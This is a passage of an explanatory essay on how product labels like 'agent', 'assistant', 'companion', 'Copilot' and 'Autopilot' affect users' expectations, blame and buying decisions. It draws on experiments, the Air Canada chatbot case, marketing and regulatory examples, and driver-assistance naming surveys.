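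### Credit and blame for AI art

The managers divided responsibility among a list of choices that did not include the company that built the AI. Some who gave points to "the AI system" may have meant its makers, which would be much more reasonable than blaming software.

An earlier experiment on art did distinguish between the people involved. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait, for $432,500. The sellers, a French collective called Obvious, had relied on code that another artist, Robbie Barrat, had shared online. The sale led to a dispute over who deserved credit, and much of the publicity credited the AI.

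In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that people differ in how humanlike they consider an AI system that generates art, and that those who see it as more humanlike assign it more responsibility. They then varied the language in a story about an AI-generated artwork, describing the AI either as a tool in the artist's hands or as an agent that creates. The agent version made the AI seem more humanlike. It also reduced the responsibility people assigned to the artist and increased what they assigned to the technologists who developed the system.

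So when a description moves responsibility away from the user, some of it can go to other people rather than to the machine. This is fair when a system fails because its developers built it badly, and a word that directs attention to them then does some good. But blaming the developers doesn't excuse a manager who signs off on a budget without reading it.

The art experiment varied a whole description, not just the word "agent", and its participants were outsiders judging other people's work. A manager dividing up responsibility for documents she has just reviewed has a motive to protect herself, so her answers may differ.

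### Three meanings of "agent"

One problem with "agent" is that the word already had two established meanings when software companies adopted it, and they imply opposite answers about who is to blame.

| Meaning | Example | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software that acts | A program that books appointments | The word doesn't settle it |
| In law, someone who acts for another | A broker who signs a contract for a client | Usually the person represented, if the agent acted within its authority, and sometimes the agent too |
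| In ethics, a responsible actor | An adult who decides to tell a lie | The actor |

The computing sense of "agent" does not imply responsibility. A thermostat is an agent under some versions of the definition, but nobody seriously holds it responsible for a cold house.

In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who is answerable for what the agent does in that role. If a company authorizes a broker to buy a building, the broker's signature commits the company. The law often holds the principal even to acts the agent only appeared to have permission for, because outsiders can't see what the two agreed privately. The agent can also be liable, for instance for fraud, because the agent is a person whom others can sue.

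In ethics, an agent is a being that can understand reasons, choose between actions and deserve praise or blame for its choice. Calling something an agent in this sense assigns it some responsibility for what it does. Parents answer for a toddler's behaviour partly because the toddler is not yet such an agent.

These meanings are easily confused. Wiles and colleagues quote a definition of AI agents as software that pursues goals "on behalf of human principals", which uses legal vocabulary. But a program is not a legal person, and it has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A company that sells an "agent" may intend only the first meaning. A customer who understands the word in the second sense would expect the company to take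 responsibility for whatever the software does, and one who understands it in the third might blame the software instead. People who attribute more of a mind to a system are presumably more likely to understand the word in the third sense.

### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, the airline tried to separate itself from its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. He bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow this. The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that explained the policy correctly.

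Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This is an odd use of the legal term "agent", since a company is normally liable for what its agents tell customers on its behalf. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission.

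Rivers rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy on the other page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Rivers ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

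The decision does not bind other courts. It was based on who ran the website and what a customer could reasonably believe, not on whether anyone had called the chatbot an agent or an assistant. A company can therefore be liable for a system even if its staff or customers have come to see the system as responsible for itself.

The accountability shift can still matter in such a case, because someone has to bring the claim. Moffatt held the airline responsible and pursued it for a few hundred dollars. A customer who concluded that the bot had made a mistake, as the staff in Krass's example say Kevin did, might not have brought a claim.

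Companies can protect accountability by deciding beforehand who answers for each system. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who is accountable for each agent's work and setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. Their experiment did not test whether these measures would restore careful checking. Naming one person might lead others to check less, because the responsibility would clearly belong to someone else.

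### "Agent" against "assistant"

Companies often have to choose between "agent" and "assistant" for the same product, but no published experiment appears to have changed only that word. Neither Langer and colleagues nor Pauketat and colleagues tested "agent", and Epstein and colleagues compared it with "tool".

A useful experiment would need tasks in which the system acts, such as by sending an email or making a payment, as well as tasks in which it only writes an answer. It would also need to vary the label separately from whether the user or the system starts the task, since Wiles and colleagues changed both together. Participants who divide up the blame for an error should be able to assign some to the developer.

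The word alone probably has little effect on most people, since even the much fuller story about ALEX-3 did not change how many errors the average manager caught.

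## How much of the label's effect survives use

Most experiments on labels and framing last a single session, so one could object that a label matters only for the first few minutes and that the product's behaviour shapes expectations over the following months. Someone on their hundredth conversation with a chatbot already knows how it talks and how often it is wrong, so they hardly need the label to know what to expect.

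The travel-agent experiment by Khadpe and colleagues supports the objection. The metaphors led people to expect different levels of warmth, but most of that difference was gone after one chat.

To put the objection in numbers, suppose the label influences a user's opinion as much as *m* conversations would. After *n* conversations, the label's share of the opinion is *m* / (*m* + *n*). If *m* is 3, that is 75% after one conversation, 13% after twenty and 3% after a hundred.

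This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the label doesn't influence the conversations themselves, which may be wrong. A user's first belief about a product can persist if it changes how they write and therefore how the model replies. For example, someone who has downloaded a "companion" may bring it personal problems instead of work. The label also affects who downloads the product.

### What heavy users do with each product

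In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT, which its maker presents mainly as an assistant, and 101 users of Replika. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Participants ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play for them, from 1 (least important) to 16 (most important).

ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" (14.2 on average) and "tool" (14.0) highest and "friend" (7.2) much lower. Replika users ranked "friend" first (13.0), but they ranked "advisor" second (10.6) and "assistant" (10.0) as high as "partner". The two groups ranked "teammate" about equally.

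The researchers also interviewed 15 people from each group. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted company and thirteen of the ChatGPT users mainly wanted help with tasks, as the marketing would suggest. Yet about half of the Replika users also used it for practical tasks, such as writing or learning a foreign language, and about a third of the ChatGPT users confided in it. One had moved to a new city, felt isolated and began using ChatGPT "like a counselor". Another first asked about his son's chronic illness and later turned to it for emotional support.

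People who use AI less heavily also turn to general-purpose products for companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report that a third of the 2,028 British adults they surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. This matters for laws that define companion chatbots by function.

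So a label doesn't confine people to one kind of use. It might still influence what they believe about the product, and here Manoli and colleagues found large differences between the groups:

| What users rated | Replika users' rating minus ChatGPT users' rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Love for the chatbot | 1.31 |
| Trust based on the relationship | 1.20 |
| How much of a mind it has | 1.19 |
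| Its sentience | 1.09 |
| Its moral agency, such as a sense of right and wrong | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Trust in its performance | 0.05 (not significant) |

Replika users rated their chatbot higher on care and feeling but did not trust its answers more. The label may not explain this pattern, because users chose their own products and each product attracted different people. Replika users were on average more than seven years older, had less education and lower incomes, and reported more depression. They were also more inclined to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit (by 0.76 standard deviations) and to attribute human qualities to robots in general (by 0.50).

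Someone who already thinks this way would probably see a mind in Replika under any label. Months of using Replika may also have encouraged these beliefs. Manoli and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured, such as why a person went looking for a companion. One man they interviewed had tried Replika on a whim when he was separated from his wife and lonely.

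The products differ as well, since Replika has an avatar and lets users choose whether it is their friend or their romantic partner. The survey also reached only people who were still using Replika. Anyone who found the idea of an AI companion silly had presumably stopped, so the remaining users may be far more devoted than the average person who downloads it.

Manoli and colleagues noticed that the survey answers matched the marketing more closely than the interview answers did. They suggest that people's ideas of what a chatbot is for may differ from how they use it. If so, people could keep describing a product by its label long after they have stopped using it that way.

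### Weeks with a chatbot

Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The 155 who finished included 78 Replika users, who had not sought out a companion.

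At the end of the study, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. In a survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting.

Replika's label, avatar and conversation together had no detectable effect on these outcomes, so the label alone is unlikely to have had a large one. But a trial of this size would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The trial also had no group with an assistant, so it can't show whether the label "companion" leads people to see more of a mind in a chatbot.

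The study does show how much people can differ under the same label. Those who most wanted company on the first day attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Those who attributed more of these qualities to it also reported a greater effect on their social lives (0.52), generally for the better. Everyone in this group had the same product with the same name, so the differences must come from the users or from how their conversations went.

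In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned the type of conversation, so some people could talk about anything, some got a daily personal question of the kind they might discuss with a companion, and some got a daily impersonal question of the kind they might discuss with an assistant.

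In their revised paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. The March 2025 version had reported small advantages for voice over text among people who spent equal time chatting. But people chatted longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 with text), so comparing those with equal times undoes the random assignment. Someone who chats for six minutes a day by text is unusually keen compared with other text users, but six minutes is about average for the engaging voice.

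People who chose to chat more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. This is a correlation, and loneliness may have led them to chat more.

Neither trial varied the label. Fang and colleagues varied the subjects people discuss, which a label might influence, and found no reliable effect on well-being. This doesn't rule out an effect on what people believe about the chatbot.

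Two earlier studies that Guingrich and Graziano review suggest that attachment doesn't depend on a social label. In one, 118 people talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot designed for socializing, seven times over three weeks. They felt less drawn to it over time and did not come to see it as a friend. In the other, people who were encouraged to have social and emotional conversations with popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Copilot, became more attached over five weeks. Mitsuku was much worse at conversation than today's language models, which may explain the difference.

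Experience with one product may also affect how people see the next. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recruited 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai to chat once a week with a plain chatbot built for the study. How participants saw their own companion predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week the two sets of ratings grew more alike. Participants may have carried over expectations learned from their companion, or they may simply tend to rate any chatbot high or low.

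### Same label, different behaviour

To test behaviour alone, Kirk and colleagues changed a language model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder by a controlled amount. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The 2,028 British adults in the study were each asked to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topics (personal or political) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations, but they did not vary the label.

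Some effects of behaviour faded quickly. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People also placed the warm versions 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, but this difference did not change significantly after the first week.

Beliefs about AI in general took longer to form. After a month, people who had talked to a warm version were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. In a parallel trial with 1,506 other people, a single conversation had no significant effect on that belief a month later. The objection is therefore correct that behaviour can shape beliefs over weeks, but not all effects of behaviour outlast first impressions.

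A chatbot's warm manner can also affect users within minutes. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) includes Alessia Telari's account of two experiments with Italian participants, most of them young adults. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a language model that was told to be warm and empathetic, told to be factual and unemotional, or given no special instructions. The warm version made people feel closer to it and credit it with more capacity for emotion. The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied whether the chatbot made small talk or asked deep personal questions. The chatbot's manner mattered more than the depth of its questions. Deeper questions increased closeness only indirectly, by getting people to disclose more about themselves.

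*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) had the opposite result. The researchers used a language model to write both sides of 2,240 short conversations. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or implying a romance. In others, it showed no special behaviour. People then read some of the conversations and rated the chatbot.

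Among 628 American readers, the companion-like behaviours made the chatbot slightly less likeable and less trusted as a source of information. Among 3,646 readers in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, they also made it seem less humanlike and lowered emotional trust. The effects were tiny in the larger study (coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06) and no larger in magnitude than −0.13 in the smaller one.

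The conflict may come from who gave the ratings. Kirk's and Telari's participants had the conversation themselves, whereas Anthis and colleagues asked outsiders to read a transcript. Sympathy can seem insincere to someone reading about another person's problem.

Some of the behaviours were also extreme. Claiming a relationship with the user, for example by answering a question with "Well, my darling", lowered every rating in both studies. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that people preferred moderate warmth to the highest level. A company therefore can't assume that more companion-like behaviour will make its product more appealing, though neither result suggests that a companion should avoid such behaviour altogether.

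### Comparing the sizes

The mental-health experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues offers the best comparison of description and behaviour because it measured the effects of both on the same scale. Describing the GPT-3 chatbot as caring, rather than as having no motives, raised its empathy rating by 1.09 points out of 7. Among people who read that their chatbot was caring, GPT-3 scored 3.28 points higher than ELIZA, a difference three times as large.

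That ratio is not a general rule, because few pairs of products differ as much as GPT-3 and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The description also had no significant effect on ELIZA's ratings, so its influence depends on how the program behaves. There may therefore be no single figure for the label's effect.

Other studies used different scales and questions, but their results can be expressed as percentages of each scale's range. For example, Chen and colleagues' companion film raised belief in AI's emotional capacities by 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 9% of the range (0.53 / 6).

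| What differed | What people rated | Difference (% of scale) | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold metaphor | Warmth of the travel agent | 21 | Before the chat |
| Warm or cold metaphor | Warmth of the travel agent | 4 (may be chance) | After one chat |
| Companion film or other groups | Emotional capacities of language models | 9 | Soon after the film |
| Warm or cold behaviour (Kirk and colleagues) | Friend rather than tool | 14 | Over four weeks |
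| Warm or cold behaviour (Kirk and colleagues) | Whether AI seems conscious | 11 | After four weeks |
| Warm or cold behaviour (Kirk and colleagues) | Whether AI is conscious | 5 | After four weeks |

A description can evidently shift opinion as much as behaviour does, at least at first. Researchers have followed the effects of behaviour for a month and found that some of them last, but nobody seems to have followed the effects of a label for that long.

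Both sides of the comparison probably overstate what happens in the market. The metaphors and the film were much richer than a one-word label. Kirk and colleagues compared warm versions with versions they had deliberately made cold. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already moderately warm, so two competing products may differ less in behaviour than the versions in the trial did.

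### The missing experiment

To find out whether a label's effect survives use, researchers would have to vary the label and the behaviour separately and follow people for weeks. No such trial appears to have been published. The simplest design has four groups:

| | Warm behaviour | Plain behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Companion" | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "Assistant" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All participants would use the same underlying model. Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 would give the average effect of the label, and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 would give the average effect of behaviour. The researchers would ask the same questions before the first conversation, straight after it and every week for at least a month. If the objection is right, answers should differ between the two labels at the start and be nearly the same by the end.

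The design would also show whether the label changes how people react to a given behaviour. "My darling" might please someone who signed up for a companion and annoy someone who wanted an assistant. In that case the label would keep its influence for as long as people use the product, because it would set their standard for judging each reply. The average over all four groups could hide this effect if the label raised ratings of warm behaviour and lowered ratings of plain behaviour by the same amount.

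A trial of labels should let participants choose their own topics. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to personal conversations scored 5.7 points higher on seeing their chatbot as a friend than people assigned to discuss politics. If the word "companion" leads people to talk about their feelings, those conversations could give the label a lasting effect, which a trial with fixed topics would miss.

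Halfway through a study, researchers could change the product's label for some participants without changing its behaviour. If those participants reacted to the new label, it would show that the word still matters to people who know the product well. Companies relabel existing products, as Microsoft did with Copilot, but they tend to change the features at the same time, which makes the label's effect hard to isolate.

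Such a trial would be large but feasible. It would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of the same size between the label's effect on warm behaviour and its effect on plain behaviour would require about 3,100 people, roughly 1.5 times as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited for their four-week trial.

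## Why companies choose one label over another

A label can be very valuable to a seller even if its effect fades within weeks, because people usually decide whether to try or buy a product before they know it well. Companies rarely explain publicly why they chose one word over another, so outsiders mostly have to infer the motives from advertising and from how the company makes money.

### What a seller gains from each word

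The first benefit of a well-chosen label is that it gets people to try the product. Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more eager to try a travel bot when its description suggested competence, and a familiar job title is an easy way to suggest it. Lattice, which makes human resources (HR) software, launched its agent-building platform with a "starter pack" of ready-made agents. Peng (2025), in *AI for All*, lists agents such as Interview Coach, Travel Help Desk and Onboarding Concierge. A new customer can guess what each one is for without knowing how it works.

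Calling a product an "agent" helps a seller charge more than it could for another chatbot. Peng promises agents that "do real work, not just chat", and buyers generally value finished work more than advice on how to do it.

Calling a product an "employee" invites buyers to compare its price with a wage. Suppose a clerk earns $4,000 for 160 hours a month, and a program can do 40 of those hours. A price of $500 a month looks excessive next to office software at $30, but cheap next to the $1,000 the clerk earns for those 40 hours. This comparison leaves out supervision. If someone on the same wage spends 24 hours a month checking the program's work, the saving drops to $400, which is $100 less than the program's price.

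Large AI companies now encourage buyers to compare AI products with human workers. According to O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools for managing teams of agents between April and June 2026, and the industry advertises many such tools as digital colleagues. Sellers can also compare a product's price with the cost of labour when they use a more modest label. Microsoft's advertising for Copilot, for example, included the line "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours".

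Calling a product a "companion" may increase the time people spend with it. People who read a warm description of the travel bot chatted with it for about four minutes longer. Longer chats help a company that sells advertising or worries about cancelled subscriptions, but every reply uses computing power, so a heavy user who pays a flat fee can lose the company money. The label also doesn't guarantee that people will keep using the product. A month after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, most people assigned to Replika had stopped chatting with it.

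The labels "assistant" and "copilot" reassure people that a human is still in charge. Lattice gives the same reassurance in different words. Peng begins the announcement with the belief that AI "shouldn't replace people", and HR Tech Feed's *Lattice Announces new solutions including Lattice MCP* reports that Lattice's chief executive, Sarah Franklin, told a conference that "People aren't tokens". The manager who pays for the software wants it to do people's work, but the staff who have to use it want to keep their jobs. Peng addresses both by offering agents that do real work and promising that they will only empower people.

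### The word "AI" and the decision to buy

Researchers have studied how "AI" affects buyers more than they have studied any other label, and the term often puts buyers off. In 2024 Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published six experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, people read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence", according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). Other experiments covered cars, customer service and medical diagnosis.

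Mentioning AI made people consistently less willing to buy. The drop was larger for risky purchases, such as cars and diagnostic tools, than for vacuum cleaners. The researchers attribute the drop to lower emotional trust. In *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’* (Rogelberg, 2024), Gursoy also gives a simpler explanation, that many people don't see what AI would add to a household appliance.

Landymore's *Something Hilarious Happens When Potential Customers See That a Product Has AI* describes a comparison of two groups of about 100 people each. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the measured effects were probably at least that big. But small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the true effects may be smaller.

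The experiments compared "AI" with other favorable descriptions. Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* reports that one television was described as "AI-powered" and the other as having "new technology". Landymore quotes "equipped with cutting-edge technologies" as another alternative. The experiments therefore show that "AI" is a worse advertisement than "cutting-edge", but they leave open whether it is worse than saying nothing.

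A survey of about 4,000 Americans suggests a milder reaction. Parks Associates' *Here's a Tip to Companies* reports that 18% would be more likely to buy a product they liked if its advertising mentioned AI, 24% would be less likely, and 58% thought it would make no difference. Landymore adds that 24% to 27% of people aged 18 to 44 would be more likely to buy. People can be wrong when they predict their own behavior, but these answers suggest that a seller's best choice depends on its customers' age.

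The broadest evidence comes from *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), in which Meike Zehnle, Christian Hildebrand and Ana Valenzuela combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. On average, AI lowered consumers' responses by 0.21 standard deviations. This means that a random person who had encountered AI would give a lower rating than a random person who had encountered the alternative about 56% of the time. Results ranged from −2.43 to 1.66 standard deviations. If the true effects follow a bell curve, that much variation implies that AI improves people's responses in roughly a third of settings. Because the analysis covers reactions to many kinds of AI, the average is not an estimate of the effect of putting the word "AI" on a product label.

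Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's university, says people trust AI that feels like a helpful assistant more than AI that seems awkwardly human. This would favour "assistant" over "employee". But comparing experiments can't isolate the label's effect, because researchers probably give an "assistant" different tasks from those they give a "robot".

Buyers can be reluctant to pay for AI and still expect it to work well. In the mouse experiment by von Felten and colleagues, students rated their expected performance at 3.61 out of 7 without AI, and at 5.57 and 5.64 with the two fake AI systems. In interviews afterwards, some described the mouse with "predictive AI" as "smoother" and "faster" although it had not helped them, so a seller could use sincere remarks like these as testimonials.

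The word "AI" also attracts particular buyers. *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers* (Stone) describes research by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, which found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Some of the advertising may be aimed at investors. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) cites reports that startups that mention AI attract 15% to 50% more investment than those that don't. These startups may differ in other ways, but if investors do reward the word, a company has a reason to use it even when it puts off a few shoppers.

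### One name for many Copilots

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for a range of products. In 2025 it called the consumer version a "companion" and the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, a digital assistant. The business version appears in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and in a chatbot then named Business Chat.

With a shared name, a company doesn't have to introduce each product from scratch. Someone who likes Copilot in Word knows what to look for in Excel. Fast Company traces the spread of the name partly to Microsoft's efforts to win paying business customers. But customers may expect every Copilot to have the same abilities.

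The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) examined Microsoft's advertising of Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data". The division, which is part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, opened the inquiry on its own initiative. Copilot in Word can create documents and Copilot in PowerPoint can create slides, but Business Chat could draft the same content only as text, which the user then had to copy into the other program.

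The division concluded that, given these claims and the use of "Copilot" for everything, consumers "would not necessarily understand the differences". It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose Business Chat's limits. It neither asked Microsoft to change the name nor objected to the word "copilot" as a description of what the software does.

This conclusion is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the division relied on its own judgment of what consumers would understand, as it does when it has no reliable survey. Microsoft supplied limited customer feedback that showed no confusion between the products, but customers who misunderstand a product don't necessarily complain.

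The decision also addresses a problem seen in the mouse experiment. Microsoft had advertised that 67% to 75% of users "say they are more productive", based on a survey of 885 people. The division objected that feeling more productive is not the same as being more productive, and that people's answers may be biased because they know Copilot is supposed to make them productive. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations. By then it had renamed Business Chat "Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat", adding the shared name "Copilot" to the chatbot's name.

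### Agent washing

Some companies change a product's label and little else. The technology advisory firm Gartner (2025) calls it "agent washing" when companies rebrand assistants, chatbots and older automation as agents, even though these products have no substantial ability to act as agents. The older automation includes programs that repeat fixed steps, such as copying figures from invoices into a spreadsheet.

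In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies selling agents were real. Its announcement gives no exact total, no method and no test for what counts as real. The announcement also mentions a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll asked how much their organizations had invested in agents, so it can't be the source of the estimate. The figure is best treated as an analyst's opinion, from a firm that earns money by guiding buyers through confusing markets.

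The later evidence also comes from Gartner. In a survey published in October, Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing-technology leaders testing or using agents said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Genuine agents can also fall short, so this figure doesn't show how many were mislabelled. In May, Gartner (2026) warned that sellers of supply-chain planning software were relabelling conventional automation as "agentic", which could lock buyers into the wrong product for years. Regulators have pursued some companies for deceptive AI claims, but neither they nor independent researchers appear to have counted the products relabelled as agents.

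It can be hard to tell from a product's description whether it is an assistant or an agent. Lattice's ready-made agents include an IT Help Desk that answers repetitive questions and a Business Review Coach that summarizes goals and feedback, which sounds like the work of an assistant. But the platform also automates tasks such as preparing plans for new employees, so whether "agent" is accurate depends on which part a customer uses.

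Fear of angry customers may not do much to deter sellers from falsely claiming to use AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla had 401 Americans read about a fictitious health insurer that either claimed to use AI or denied it, and then told them whether it really did. Participants thought no worse of the insurer when its claim to use AI was false than when it was true. A false denial did lower their opinion of it, compared with a true one.

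An insurer is an unusual test case, though. In every version of the story, the policy covered less than the customer had hoped, and people may suspect that insurers use AI to refuse claims, so learning that this one had no AI might even have been a relief. A company that buys an "agent" and gets a chatbot would probably be less forgiving, because it didn't get what it paid for.

### Lattice's digital workers

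Lattice found in 2024 that a label can also go too far. On July 9, Franklin (2024) announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment* that the company would be the first to give AI "digital workers" official employee records. Customers would be able to train these workers and assign them goals and a manager, "just as any person would be." A picture showed a digital worker named Piper on an organizational chart.

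Lattice had a commercial reason to prefer "worker" to "tool", because it sold the software for keeping the records. If AI systems are workers, companies need personnel software to manage them, whereas an IT department can look after tools. The label also flattered Lattice's customers in HR. Franklin later told HR Brew (*Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout*, 2024) that HR departments should oversee AI and that "this is HR’s moment".

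Critics online accused Lattice of equating software with people. On July 12 the company added to its announcement that it would "not further pursue digital workers in the product". In August, Franklin called the reaction a misunderstanding. She said that digital workers would have had a separate type of record, shown in a different colour on the chart, and that the purpose was to make a human accountable for each AI system. Naming a responsible person is sensible, and Wiles and colleagues also recommend it. But Lattice had emphasized in the announcement how similar digital workers would be to other employees, so readers understandably missed the distinction.

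Lattice dropped the employee records but still wanted to sell AI that does work, and it launched its agent platform less than a year later. *January 2026 Product Updates* (Sablon, 2026) calls the company's AI simply "the Lattice Agent". Other companies were less cautious, and the survey by Wiles and colleagues found that they put AI agents on their organization charts.

### The case for the sellers

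Sellers reasonably argue that people need familiar words to find and understand a product. A manager is more likely to search for a scheduling assistant than for "a language model with access to our calendar". Lattice applies the same reasoning to the rest of its software. Sablon describes a feature that lets customers replace Lattice's terms, such as "Review" or "Growth Area", with their own, and says that this "reduces rollout friction, boosts adoption". Sablon gives no figures, but the claim is plausible.

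Labels can also help buyers choose between products. Gartner recommends assistants for simple information retrieval, automation for routine work and agents where the software has to make decisions. That advice is only useful if sellers use the words consistently, but each seller can gain by using "agent" a little more loosely than its competitors do.

A label can also overstate what a product can do at first, then become accurate as the product improves. In June 2025 Gartner thought AI models were too immature to pursue complex business goals independently. A year later O'Donnell, who objects to calling agents "coworkers", acknowledged that they had become measurably better at complicated tasks. Because many products run on rented models, a seller can sometimes make a disappointing agent capable by switching to a newer model. Gartner itself predicted that 33% of business applications would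 include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024.

A customer who signs a contract today still has to work with the current version. The advertising division addressed this in the Copilot case by letting Microsoft keep the name, as long as it told customers that they would have to do the copying and pasting themselves.

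## What happened when driver-assistance names were tested and restricted

Microsoft kept the name Copilot, but several governments have pressed carmakers to drop similar names for driver-assistance systems. Carmakers sold similar systems under names as different as "Autopilot" and "Traffic Jam Assist", so researchers could study what each name led drivers to expect. Regulators had a strong reason to act because drivers who expect too much of these systems can die.

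These systems provide partial automation. The car controls its speed and its position in the lane at the same time, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over without warning. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). From Level 3 upwards, the car does the driving under at least some conditions, and the driver may stop watching until the car asks for help. A name that makes a Level 2 system sound like Level 3 therefore misleads drivers about whether they have to keep watching the road.

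*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes three fatal crashes of Teslas running on Autopilot. In one, in Florida in March 2019, a car drove under the side of a tractor-trailer, and its sensors had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Tesla's manual called the steering function a "hands-on feature".

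### A survey about names alone

In 2018 the institute ran a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, which Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name*, analysed. Each driver heard two of five names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while using a system with that name. The interviewers did not mention the carmaker or describe the system. The press published the shares who thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel for four of the names. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* gives three of these figures, and the news site InsideEVs adds the one for Super Cruise:

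| Name | Carmaker | Hands off the wheel is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi and Acura | 21% |

About 800 people answered for each name (2,005 × 2 / 5), so the 15-point gap between "Autopilot" and the next-highest name is too large to be due to chance. Many more people thought it was safe to look at the scenery, read a book, text or talk on a cellphone with Autopilot than with the other systems. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. "Autopilot" had the largest share of people who thought each activity was safe, while the other four names differed less from one another.

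Few experiments on AI labels isolate the effect of a name this well, but "Autopilot" was already famous. Some respondents had presumably seen Tesla's cars on the news or heard the company's promises, so they may have been answering about the product they knew rather than the name. A survey with invented names would avoid this problem.

A name can also make a system sound less capable than it is. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, with a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, yet only 27% thought it safe to let go of the wheel. A low number in the table is a good result for the other systems, but for Super Cruise it means that most people did not guess that the system allows hands-free driving.

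IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reported that 53% of regular Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Yet people who knew only the names had thought Super Cruise sounded less permissive than ProPILOT Assist.

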